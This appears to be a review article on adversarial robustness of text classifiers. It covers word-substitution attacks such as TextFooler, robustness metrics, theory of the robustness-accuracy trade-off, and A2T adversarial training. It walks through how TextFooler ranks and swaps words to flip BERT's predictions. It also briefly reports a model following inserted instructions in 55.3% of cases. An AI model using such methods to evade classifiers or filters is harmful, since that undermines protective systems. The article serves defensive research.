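# Robustness and generalisation in text models under adversarial training, robust optimisation and consistency regularisation

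## Textual adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A textual adversarial example is a text that someone has changed slightly, keeping its meaning and its correct label, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, replacing a few words of a film review with near-synonyms can change a model's classification from "negative" to "positive", while a human reader notices only a slightly odd style. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes.

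Attacks on text classifiers predate modern neural networks. *TCAB* (2022), which presents a large benchmark of such attacks, dates them to spammers who began evading spam filters nearly twenty years earlier. Attacks have since become much easier, because anyone can download general-purpose attack software and because classifiers have grown more alike now that so many start from the same few pretrained models.

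A text classifier is a function that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable values called parameters. The network computes a score for each label, usually a probability, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures the gap between the network's output and the correct label. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the small changes to them that would lower the loss fastest. An attacker who can compute the gradient with respect to the input can use it to find changes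 to the input that would raise the loss.

Networks work on numbers, so they represent each token (a word or word fragment) as a vector called its embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get nearby vectors. This helps in finding synonyms, but nearby vectors can also belong to antonyms, since words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts.

Most of the models in the experiments learned in two stages. During pretraining, a model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task, often only a few thousand. BERT's base version, with about 110 million parameters, is tiny by present standards, but researchers still usually use it to study word substitution.

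### A word-substitution attack step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that later researchers have used again and again to test defences. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters or gradients. It is enough to submit texts and read back the predicted label with its confidence score. (A hard-label attack makes do with the label alone.)

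One of their examples comes from MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The correct label is negative.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model, and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

influence of a word = score with the word − score without it

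If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance score. It then rules out replacing function words such as "the" and "when", because that would break the grammar.

TextFooler works through the words in a sentence, starting with the most influential. For each word, it collects up to 50 nearest neighbours as candidate replacements, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity with it above 0.7 (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction). The sentence containing the candidate must also stay close enough to the previous version, as measured by a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors.

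TextFooler tests the surviving candidates on the model one by one. If any change the prediction, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In the example, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". The complaint is the same, but the classifier, a small recurrent network, switched its prediction to "positive".

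On 1,000 MR reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words on average and used 166 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. So most of the drop came from choosing which words to attack rather than from replacing words with synonyms.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found the same contrast with a different method. Their attack succeeded against BERT on 89.9% of a sample of longer film reviews. But when they substituted synonyms at random, BERT still classified about 91% of the reviews correctly in more than nine draws out of ten. Almost every text has adversarial examples close to it, but they are rare among the possible rewordings. A model can therefore work well for ordinary users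 and still fail nearly every time an attacker searches for a rewording that changes its prediction.

### Why text differs from images

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with images, and many defences for text descend from methods built for pictures. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount. The fast gradient sign method, an early and influential image attack, does this in one step:

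change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

Each pixel's value changes by at most ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. When ε is small, people cannot see the difference, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain why none of this carries over directly to text. Text is discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "slow", and a small step in the embedding space usually lands on a point that matches no word. Readers can also see every change, and a spelling or grammar checker may catch it. Most importantly, a small edit can alter the meaning, as when deleting one "not" reverses the opinion in a review.

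An attacker on text works through combinations of permitted replacements, and the set of all versions the attacker may use is called the perturbation set. If each replaceable position has its own list of options, the size of the set is the product of the lengths of those lists. For example, a sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, because keeping the original word is also an option. Attackers search a small part of this set, and defenders have to approximate the whole set.

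Every result in this field depends on whether all the texts in the set keep the correct label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and attacked texts in a shuffled mix. The labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews, but for only 85% of the pairs in a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Some failures were bad substitutions, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Others changed the right answer. If the premise mentions a kid running, "a kid is running" follows from it but "a girl is running" does not, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

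More recent work suggests that the problem can be large. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used character, word and sentence edits to attack Jev, a model that picks an answer from supplied options. Across all their tasks, at least one edit caused an error on 69.7% of the texts that Jev had first answered correctly. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other language models, not shown the correct answer, could still recover it from the edited text. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, it fell from 93.9% to 73.5%. The check also rejects edits that mislead the checking models but would not mislead a person, so the true rate may lie between the two figures. Even so, a success rate measured without checking the labels is likely to be too high.

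The choice of permitted synonyms matters just as much. By Jin and colleagues' figures, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR was 86.6%. Yang and colleagues ran the same attack against BERT on MR with a much tighter list of at most five synonyms per word, and counted only attacks that changed less than a quarter of the words. It succeeded on 33.8% of the texts. The two teams fine-tuned separate copies of BERT, which may explain a little of the gap but hardly most of it.

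Attackers can also succeed more often by changing more words. The evolutionary attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reduced accuracy further than two established word-level attacks, but it changed almost twice as many words.

### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Three measures recur in almost every experiment. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correctly classified texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Texts that the model misclassifies before any attack don't need to be attacked, and they count as errors in both kinds of accuracy.

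Suppose that an ordinary model and a defended one face the same 1,000 test texts.

| | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 920 | 880 |
| Correct after the attack | 80 | 130 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| Attack success rate, out of texts first classified correctly | 91.3% | 85.2% |
| Attack success rate, out of all texts | 84.0% | 75.0% |

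The attack turns 840 of the ordinary model's 920 correct answers into errors, and 750 of the defended model's 880. As a share of correct answers, the attack's success rate is 91.3% against the ordinary model and 85.2% against the defended one. As a share of all 1,000 examples, the rates are 84.0% and 75.0%. The defence thus appears to lower the success rate by 6.1 percentage points under the first convention and 9.0 under the second.

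The larger figure overstates how much the defence helps. When the success rate is calculated over all texts, it equals clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, so a defence can lower it just by reducing clean accuracy. Of the 9 points in the example, 5 come from texts that now survive the attack, and the other 4 come from texts that the defended model gets wrong even without an attack.

Most researchers calculate an attack's success rate as a share of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the manual of the widely used attack library TextAttack, gives an example with 200 texts. The model misclassifies 43 of them before the attack, and the attack succeeds on 128 of the remaining 157 and fails on 29. The success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%, while accuracy under attack, which covers all 200 texts, is 29 out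 of 200, or 14.5%. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, gives the same formula for success rate.

Definitions in words are often less precise than formulas. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences, describes the success rate only as the percentage of attacks that cause a misclassification. This leaves the denominator unclear, but the paper's results show that it is clean accuracy. For one model, accuracy drops from 87.15% to 5.16%, and the reported success rate of 94.08% is that drop divided by 87.15%.

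Accuracy under attack also depends on which texts are counted. Some experiments attack only texts that the model already classifies correctly, as Yang and colleagues did with 1,000 longer film reviews. On such a sample, the two models in the table would score 8.7% and 14.8% instead of 8.0% and 13.0%, and the scores would not show the loss of clean accuracy. The best way to compare two papers is to recover the raw counts, or at least to read clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack.

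A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Accuracy under attack, whatever its denominator, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same perturbation set. The bound can be loose, as Yang and colleagues showed in experiments on MR. They gave three attacks the same candidate synonyms and the same BERT model, which had classified 956 texts correctly. TextFooler broke 323 of them, an attack based on particle-swarm search broke 580, and their own method broke 621. Testing with TextFooler alone would make 633 texts look robust, although a better search could break at least 298 of them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that rank or grade texts, found that robustness can also look misleadingly strong when the attack is allowed few attempts.

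Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which a model is proved to answer correctly on every member of the perturbation set. If only a few words may change, this can be proved by checking every combination. Yang and colleagues checked 200 film reviews this way and found that BERT withstood every permitted one-word substitution on 80% of them, and every substitution of up to four words on 32.5%. When more words may change, there are too many combinations to check, and proofs need mathematical bounds on the network's output. These bounds tend to be cautious, so a text may lack a certificate even though no attack could make the model misclassify it.

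### Four meanings of generalisation

A model generalises when what it learned from the training data also works on something new. Papers on robustness use "generalisation" in at least four senses, and a defence may improve it in one sense while harming it in another.

Generalisation, in the standard sense, means performing well on new clean text from the same source as the training data, such as other MR reviews for a model trained on MR reviews. Clean accuracy on the test set measures this.

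Researchers also test whether a model works on text from sources other than its training data, and they call its accuracy on such text out-of-distribution accuracy. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might have to judge restaurant reviews, which use different words to praise and complain. No attacker is involved, and the new texts are not altered versions of old ones.

Robust generalisation is a model's ability to stay accurate on attacked test texts. A model can learn to withstand attacks on its training texts and still fail when the same attack is applied to unseen ones. Researchers call it robust overfitting when accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training set but stalls or falls on the test set.

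A defence may not extend to kinds of attack that were not used in training. Zhang and colleagues describe an early case in which Jia and Liang retrained a reading-comprehension model on adversarial passages. The model then resisted the attack that had produced those passages but remained vulnerable to others. Similarly, according to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), methods that pull the embeddings of synonyms together help against synonym substitution but fail against misspellings or rewritten sentences. Robustness can differ widely even between threats that look related. Lan and colleagues tested models on a curated set of attacks, and the model with the lowest error rate under text edits (11.4%) gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of cases when the attacker inserted an instruction into the input.

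Readers learn little from a claim that a method "improves generalisation" unless they know which test set and which attack, if any, the evaluation used.

### Three families of defence

Adversarial training changes training inputs to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed inputs with their original labels. Robust optimisation chooses the parameters that minimise the worst loss over a specified set of inputs or distributions, such as every permitted combination of synonyms. Consistency regularisation adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output on a text differs from its output on a changed version of that text.

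The families overlap, so surveys classify them differently. Adversarial training approximates robust optimisation by using an attack in place of the true worst case, and a consistency penalty often needs an attack to supply the changed text. Zhang and colleagues place robust optimisation under adversarial training, along with data augmentation and regularisation, but they also note that robust optimisation is the general framework and the other strategies can be read as cases of it. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, also count regularisation with adversarial examples as adversarial training. They list adversarial training alongside certification and "perturbation control", which covers methods that detect and correct suspicious words.

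Papers differ most in how they classify consistency methods. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* classes penalties that align a model's outputs on clean and attacked text as regularisation. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats TRADES, an image method built on such a penalty, as a variant of adversarial training. The paper mainly divides defences into certified ones, which come with a proof, and empirical ones, which are supported only by the attacks they have withstood. Wang and Lin reserve "regularisation" for methods that need neither attacks nor synonym lists, such as label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Because the term covers different procedures, one paper's finding that "regularisation beats adversarial training" may not concern consistency penalties.

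## Why robustness might cost accuracy

Models trained to withstand attacks often do worse on ordinary data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

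Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust has to reduce its accuracy. Some have proved that on certain data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Others attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods or a shortage of training examples. The proofs concern simple artificial data and nearly all the experiments used images, so it is unclear how much of the debate applies to text.

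### Two ways to fail under attack

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies either in their original form or after a permitted change. Natural error is the share that it misclassifies in their original form, which is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly in their original form but that a permitted change can move across the decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different labels.

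In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the ordinary model had a natural error of 8.0% and a measured boundary error of 84.0%, which add up to 92.0%. The defended model had 12.0% and 75.0%, or 87.0% in total.

The equation holds for every classifier, because an input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or became so because of the attack. The equation does not imply that reducing one kind of error must increase the other, since a perfect classifier would have neither. Zhang, Xing and colleagues used this division of the error to design the TRADES training loss, which balances the two kinds.

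They also built an example in which robustness and accuracy do conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into strips of width ε that are alternately negative and positive. An attacker may move a number by up to ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any number into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the numbers with or without an attack, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

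However, the attacker in this example changes the correct answer. A number that moves into the next strip belongs to the other class, so a classifier should change its answer. Raghunathan and colleagues raise this objection in their 2019 paper, and point out that researchers normally choose perturbations too small to change the best possible answer. They add that only a constant function would never change its answer under attack in the strip example, because each number's permitted range overlaps the next one's. Loose synonym lists could produce the same effect in text. If a model must treat "dreadful" like "poor", "poor" like "mediocre", "mediocre" like "decent" and "decent" like "good", it has to give a dreadful film and a good one the same label.

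### One strong cue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data. In their example, each input is labelled +1 or −1 with equal probability and has two kinds of feature. The first feature equals the label with probability p, for example 95%. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for positive inputs and −η for negative ones, where η is small.

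Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses the average is nearly perfect on clean data.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker can move the centre of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, so that the weak features of a positive input look exactly like those of a negative one. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

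accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

The same argument works for an imaginary collection of film reviews. Each review contains one strong word, "superb" or "dreadful", which matches the verdict in 95% of cases and is ironic in the rest. It also contains hundreds of weaker word choices, each only slightly correlated with the verdict, that together always identify it. The attacker can replace these weaker words with synonyms correlated with the opposite verdict, but can't replace the strong word with its opposite.

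Suppose a review contains "superb" among words typical of negative reviews. It could be an unattacked negative review that uses "superb" ironically, or a positive review altered by an attack. The text is the same in both cases, so the classifier's label depends on whether it gives more weight to "superb" or to the other words.

| How often the classifier trusts the strong word in a conflict | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
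|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
| 20% of the time | 99% | 19% |
| 80% of the time | 96% | 76% |
| Always | 95% | 95% |

Without an attack, the strong word conflicts with the other cues in 5% of reviews, and it is wrong in all of them. After an attack, it conflicts with them in 95% of reviews and is right in all of those. In the remaining 5%, every cue points the wrong way. A classifier that follows the strong word more often when the cues conflict therefore gains 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses. The proof also covers classifiers that sometimes go against the evidence when all the cues agree, but doing so gains less accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost.

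The limit applies to every classifier regardless of how it is trained, but training determines the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives one kind of linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack when the weak features are slightly stronger. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, which gives 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

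Their image experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 92.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained one had 79.6% and 41.9%. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images gave 84.7% and 37.6%, which is 5.1 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training but 4.3 points less accuracy under attack.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can reverse all the weak evidence without changing the correct label, which is only partly realistic for text. Yang, Huang and colleagues measure the size of their attacks on BERT by the number of words replaced. If an attacker can replace only four words in a 200-word review, most of the weak evidence survives. Even without such a limit, many words have no synonym that is evidence for the opposite label. The conflict between robustness and accuracy should therefore be greatest when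 the synonym lists are long and the attacker can change many words.

One objection is that people usually read attacked reviews correctly, so they seem to be both accurate and robust classifiers already. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit brittle features that people ignore. If so, part of a model's clean accuracy comes from patterns that have little to do with the meaning of the input, and robust training would remove that part.

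### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured how close images with different labels are in four image collections, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In typical experiments on CIFAR-10, attackers may change each pixel value by up to 0.031, but the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. Every test image was also at least 0.220 from the nearest training image of another class. In the other three datasets, the distances were also more than twice the maximum change allowed, after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

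They then proved that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the attacker can move an input by less than r. The classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest example. An attacked input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier's score also changes only gradually around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness.

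Using the rule requires the distance to every possible member of a class, but no training set contains them all. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists but does not give a way to train one.

The measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the strong-and-weak-cue example are not separated, because bell curves extend indefinitely and therefore overlap. The distribution does overlap, but a sample from it would easily pass the separation test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one of them, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. A sample can therefore look well separated even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution it came from. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that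 their results do not guarantee a perfect classifier for the whole distribution, but they expect images close to another class to be too rare to matter in the test sets.

Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The network could fit the training images robustly, but that robustness failed to generalise.

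The researchers then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both figures rose, so at least part of the original loss of accuracy came from the training method. On CIFAR-10, the same version gained less than one point of clean accuracy and remained about 7 points below an ordinary network.

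The trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists, but recent work suggests that the training method is partly responsible. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images for which an attacker could change the network's prediction with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Using weaker perturbations for these images during adversarial training improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly changed its robustness.

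Ambiguous training examples seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by how often a network classified them correctly under attack during training. The lowest-ranked images often looked ambiguous or fit their labels poorly. A robust network trained only on the higher-ranked half of CIFAR-10 had almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one.

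Some of this improvement may be misleading, because an ordinary network learned less from the better half than from the worse half, which would itself narrow the gap. Dong and colleagues also suspect that the permitted ranges around ambiguous images from different classes overlap, so the hardest examples would not be separated.

### How much data robustness needs

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be hard to learn from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that each form a round cloud of points with d features. In the cases they chose, one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. With any learning method, learning a classifier with an equally low robust error against an attack of fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly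 with the square root of d.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that can only be +1 or −1. A classifier can undo small shifts in these features by rounding each one to the nearest permitted value, and robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. Text is discrete too, but rounding wouldn't help against word substitution, since the replacement is itself a valid word.

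Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) asked why robust training lowers clean accuracy, whereas Schmidt and colleagues had asked how much data robustness requires. They constructed a problem in which the best possible predictor is also perfectly robust. The correct function is a staircase, and most data points lie at the middle of a step, so a straight line fits them well. Ordinary training finds this line from a few examples, while robust training has to make the function flat around each training example. With 40 examples, robust training produces a crude staircase that predicts poorly elsewhere. With 25,000, it does better than ordinary training even on clean data.

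The following example is loosely based on *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). Suppose the correct score of an input equals its first feature, and the second feature is irrelevant. The learner uses the smallest weights that fit its training data. If the data contain no information about either feature, it gives both a weight of 0.

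Suppose we now add a correctly labelled example in which both features are 1, so the correct score is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. Their squares sum to ½, compared with 1 for the correct weights of 1 and 0. The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is further away. If the features average zero and have variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75, which shows that adding correct information can increase a model's error when there is too little of it.

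More data should then narrow the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it did when the researchers trained on larger and larger parts of CIFAR-10. Unlabelled data can help too. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, and a second model then trains robustly on the original and the newly labelled data. With 500,000 extra images, this raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network that used the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

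The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts of the whole image, accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. The loss measured for one type of perturbation may therefore be a poor predictor of the loss for another.

Experiments on sample size have produced some conflicting results. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues also found an improvement with few images but no loss of accuracy with many, and they attributed the difference to the networks' starting values. With extremely few examples, adversarial training can also reduce robustness. In *Why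 adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), adversarial training on only 20 or 50 images sometimes increased the error under attack, while larger training sets reversed the effect.

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that loosens as adversarial training gets stronger. The gap itself also grew in the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset, though a looser bound does not by itself imply a larger gap.

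More training data can also widen the gap in clean loss between robust and ordinary models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies this gap for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes whose features centre on +μ and −μ. If the attacker's maximum perturbation ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows with more data and later shrinks to zero. If ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a fixed limit above zero.

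A strong enough attacker can reverse the average evidence from each feature. With plenty of data, a robust learner therefore learns not to use the feature. With little data, it may overestimate the feature's strength and use it anyway, which happens to help on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that, when the attacker is this strong, the robust classifier's own loss on clean inputs can rise with more data.

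This does not contradict the staircase result. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe the strong attacker of Min and colleagues as one whose changes are large enough to alter the correct answer, whereas their analysis assumes that the correct answer stays the same. Which result applies depends on the perturbation set.

### Which premises carry over to text

The split into natural and boundary error applies unchanged to word substitution. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses lists of permitted substitutes chosen so that a changed text would probably keep its label, but no list guarantees this. The other arguments depend on how the sets of texts with different labels relate to each other.

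Suppose "a decent film" counts as positive and "a mediocre film" as negative, and "passable" is a permitted substitute for both adjectives. An attacker can then turn either review into "a passable film". Whatever label a model gives that text, it will be wrong for one of the two reviews, so no model can be robust on both. A model can still classify both originals correctly, so this overlap between permitted substitutes limits robustness without forcing a loss of clean accuracy.

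The situation is worse if "mediocre" is itself a permitted substitute for "decent". Any model that withstands every attack on the first review must then call "a mediocre film" positive, and so gets the second review wrong even without an attack. The strips of Zhang, Xing and colleagues and the reversible weak cues of Tsipras and colleagues both create this conflict between robustness on one input and clean accuracy on another. If no permitted rewording turns one real text into another with a different label, a model can always correct its answer on a real text without becoming less robust on any other.

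Direct conflicts are probably rare among long reviews, because two people almost never write 200-word reviews that differ only in a few synonyms. A separation test on a collection of reviews would therefore probably find large distances, but as with images, this would not prove that a model can be accurate and robust on all reviews. Conflicts are more likely in short texts and in tasks that depend on exact wording. For example, the earlier pair "a kid is running" and "a girl is running" could both be real test sentences with different correct answers.

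The sample-size argument looks more favourable for text. Raghunathan and colleagues give synonym replacement as an example of a change that keeps the correct answer. Where the synonym lists are good enough to ensure this, extra data should reduce the loss of accuracy, and unlabelled text is plentiful. The proofs also assume a learner with no prior knowledge, whereas models such as BERT have learned a great deal about which words are interchangeable before they see any labelled examples. They may therefore need far fewer labelled texts to become robust than the formulas suggest, though the experiments behind these arguments did not test this.

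## Adversarial training on rewritten text and on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training works in a cycle. The model trains on attacked texts, and the attack then looks for new weaknesses in the updated model. An ideal version would choose the parameters that minimise

average over the training texts of (highest loss on any permitted version of the text)

A sentence can have millions of permitted versions, so researchers approximate the highest loss among them. Some search for replacement words and train on the rewritten sentences. Others shift the embeddings, which lets them use the gradient methods developed for images. The shifted vectors, however, match no real word.

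### The A2T training loop

Attacks such as TextFooler are usually too slow to run throughout training, since some searches query the model tens of thousands of times for a single text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, introduced a cheaper attack and built a training loop around it. Their method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), has five steps:

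1. Train the model on the original texts for one epoch, which is one pass through the training set.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one by one, using the current model as the target.
3. Keep each rewritten text that changes the model's prediction, along with its original label. Skip the texts on which the attack fails, and stop when the number kept reaches 20% of the training set.
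4. Train for one epoch on the original and rewritten texts together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more, attacking the updated model each time.

The training loss is the sum of the losses on the original and rewritten texts, weighted equally. Rewritten texts make up one sixth of the combined training set. Yoo and Qi varied the share of training texts they attacked on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and found that 20% gave the most robust model.

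Most of A2T's time savings come from how it ranks words by importance. TextFooler needs one query per word to do this, or 200 for a 200-word review. A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding in a single forward and backward pass. It scores each word's importance as the sum of the absolute values in that word's gradient.

A2T then replaces words in order of importance. According to the appendix to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, it considers at most 20 synonyms per word, keeps the part of speech the same, and changes at most 10% of the words. It can query the model up to 200 times per text during training and 2,000 times during evaluation. A small network checks that each rewritten text stays close in meaning to the original. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took about 100 minutes with A2T and 288 minutes with TextFooler.

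The table shows BERT's results, in per cent, before and after A2T training. Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI and MNLI contain sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Training data | Success rate of A2T's own attack | Success rate of TextFooler | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 93.97 → 94.49 | 92.13 → 92.50 (Yelp) |
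| MR | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 85.40 → 85.61 | 90.60 → 88.45 (Yelp) |
| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 96.34 → 96.68 | 88.31 → 89.24 (IMDB) |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 90.29 → 90.16 | 73.34 → 73.79 (MNLI) |

The model became much more robust to the attack used in training. Against TextFooler, which has looser limits, its robustness improved clearly on IMDB, barely improved on MR and fell slightly on Yelp. Some of the gain may come from more varied training text. When Yoo and Qi added IMDB reviews machine-translated into German and back, without using an attack to generate them, the success rate of A2T's attack fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

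Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T can improve clean accuracy. It did so in six of eight comparisons, which covered BERT and its successor RoBERTa on four datasets, but no change was much larger than half a percentage point. On MR, which has about 1,000 test reviews, BERT classified two more reviews correctly with A2T. Out-of-distribution accuracy also rose in six of eight cases, but the largest change was a drop of 2.15 points. The results are better evidence that A2T does little harm to clean accuracy than that it helps.

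A2T barely changes clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about 8 points. The difference is partly explained by how mild A2T is. It changes few words, attacks few texts and keeps all the originals in the training set. The modest results against TextFooler suggest that this mildness also limits how robust the model becomes.

### When a substitution changes the correct label

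Adversarial training assumes that a rewritten text keeps its label. Yoo and Qi tested a variant, A2T-MLM, in which this assumption is less likely to hold. BERT proposes the replacements by predicting which words would fit a gap in the sentence. These words suit the grammar and context, but they need not be synonyms.

Suppose the original text is "the plot was dull", with the label "negative". Both "thin" and "great" fit in place of "dull". If the attack substitutes "great", the model will probably switch its prediction to "positive", which counts as a success. The training set then gains the sentence "the plot was great" with the label "negative".

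A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and out-of-distribution accuracy in seven of them. The largest drops in clean accuracy were on SNLI, where small differences in wording often change the answer, as in the earlier example of "kid" and "girl". SNLI was also the only dataset on which ordinary A2T reduced clean accuracy. These results fit Yoo and Qi's explanation that the drops come from substitutions that change the meaning, though the accuracy figures alone cannot prove it.

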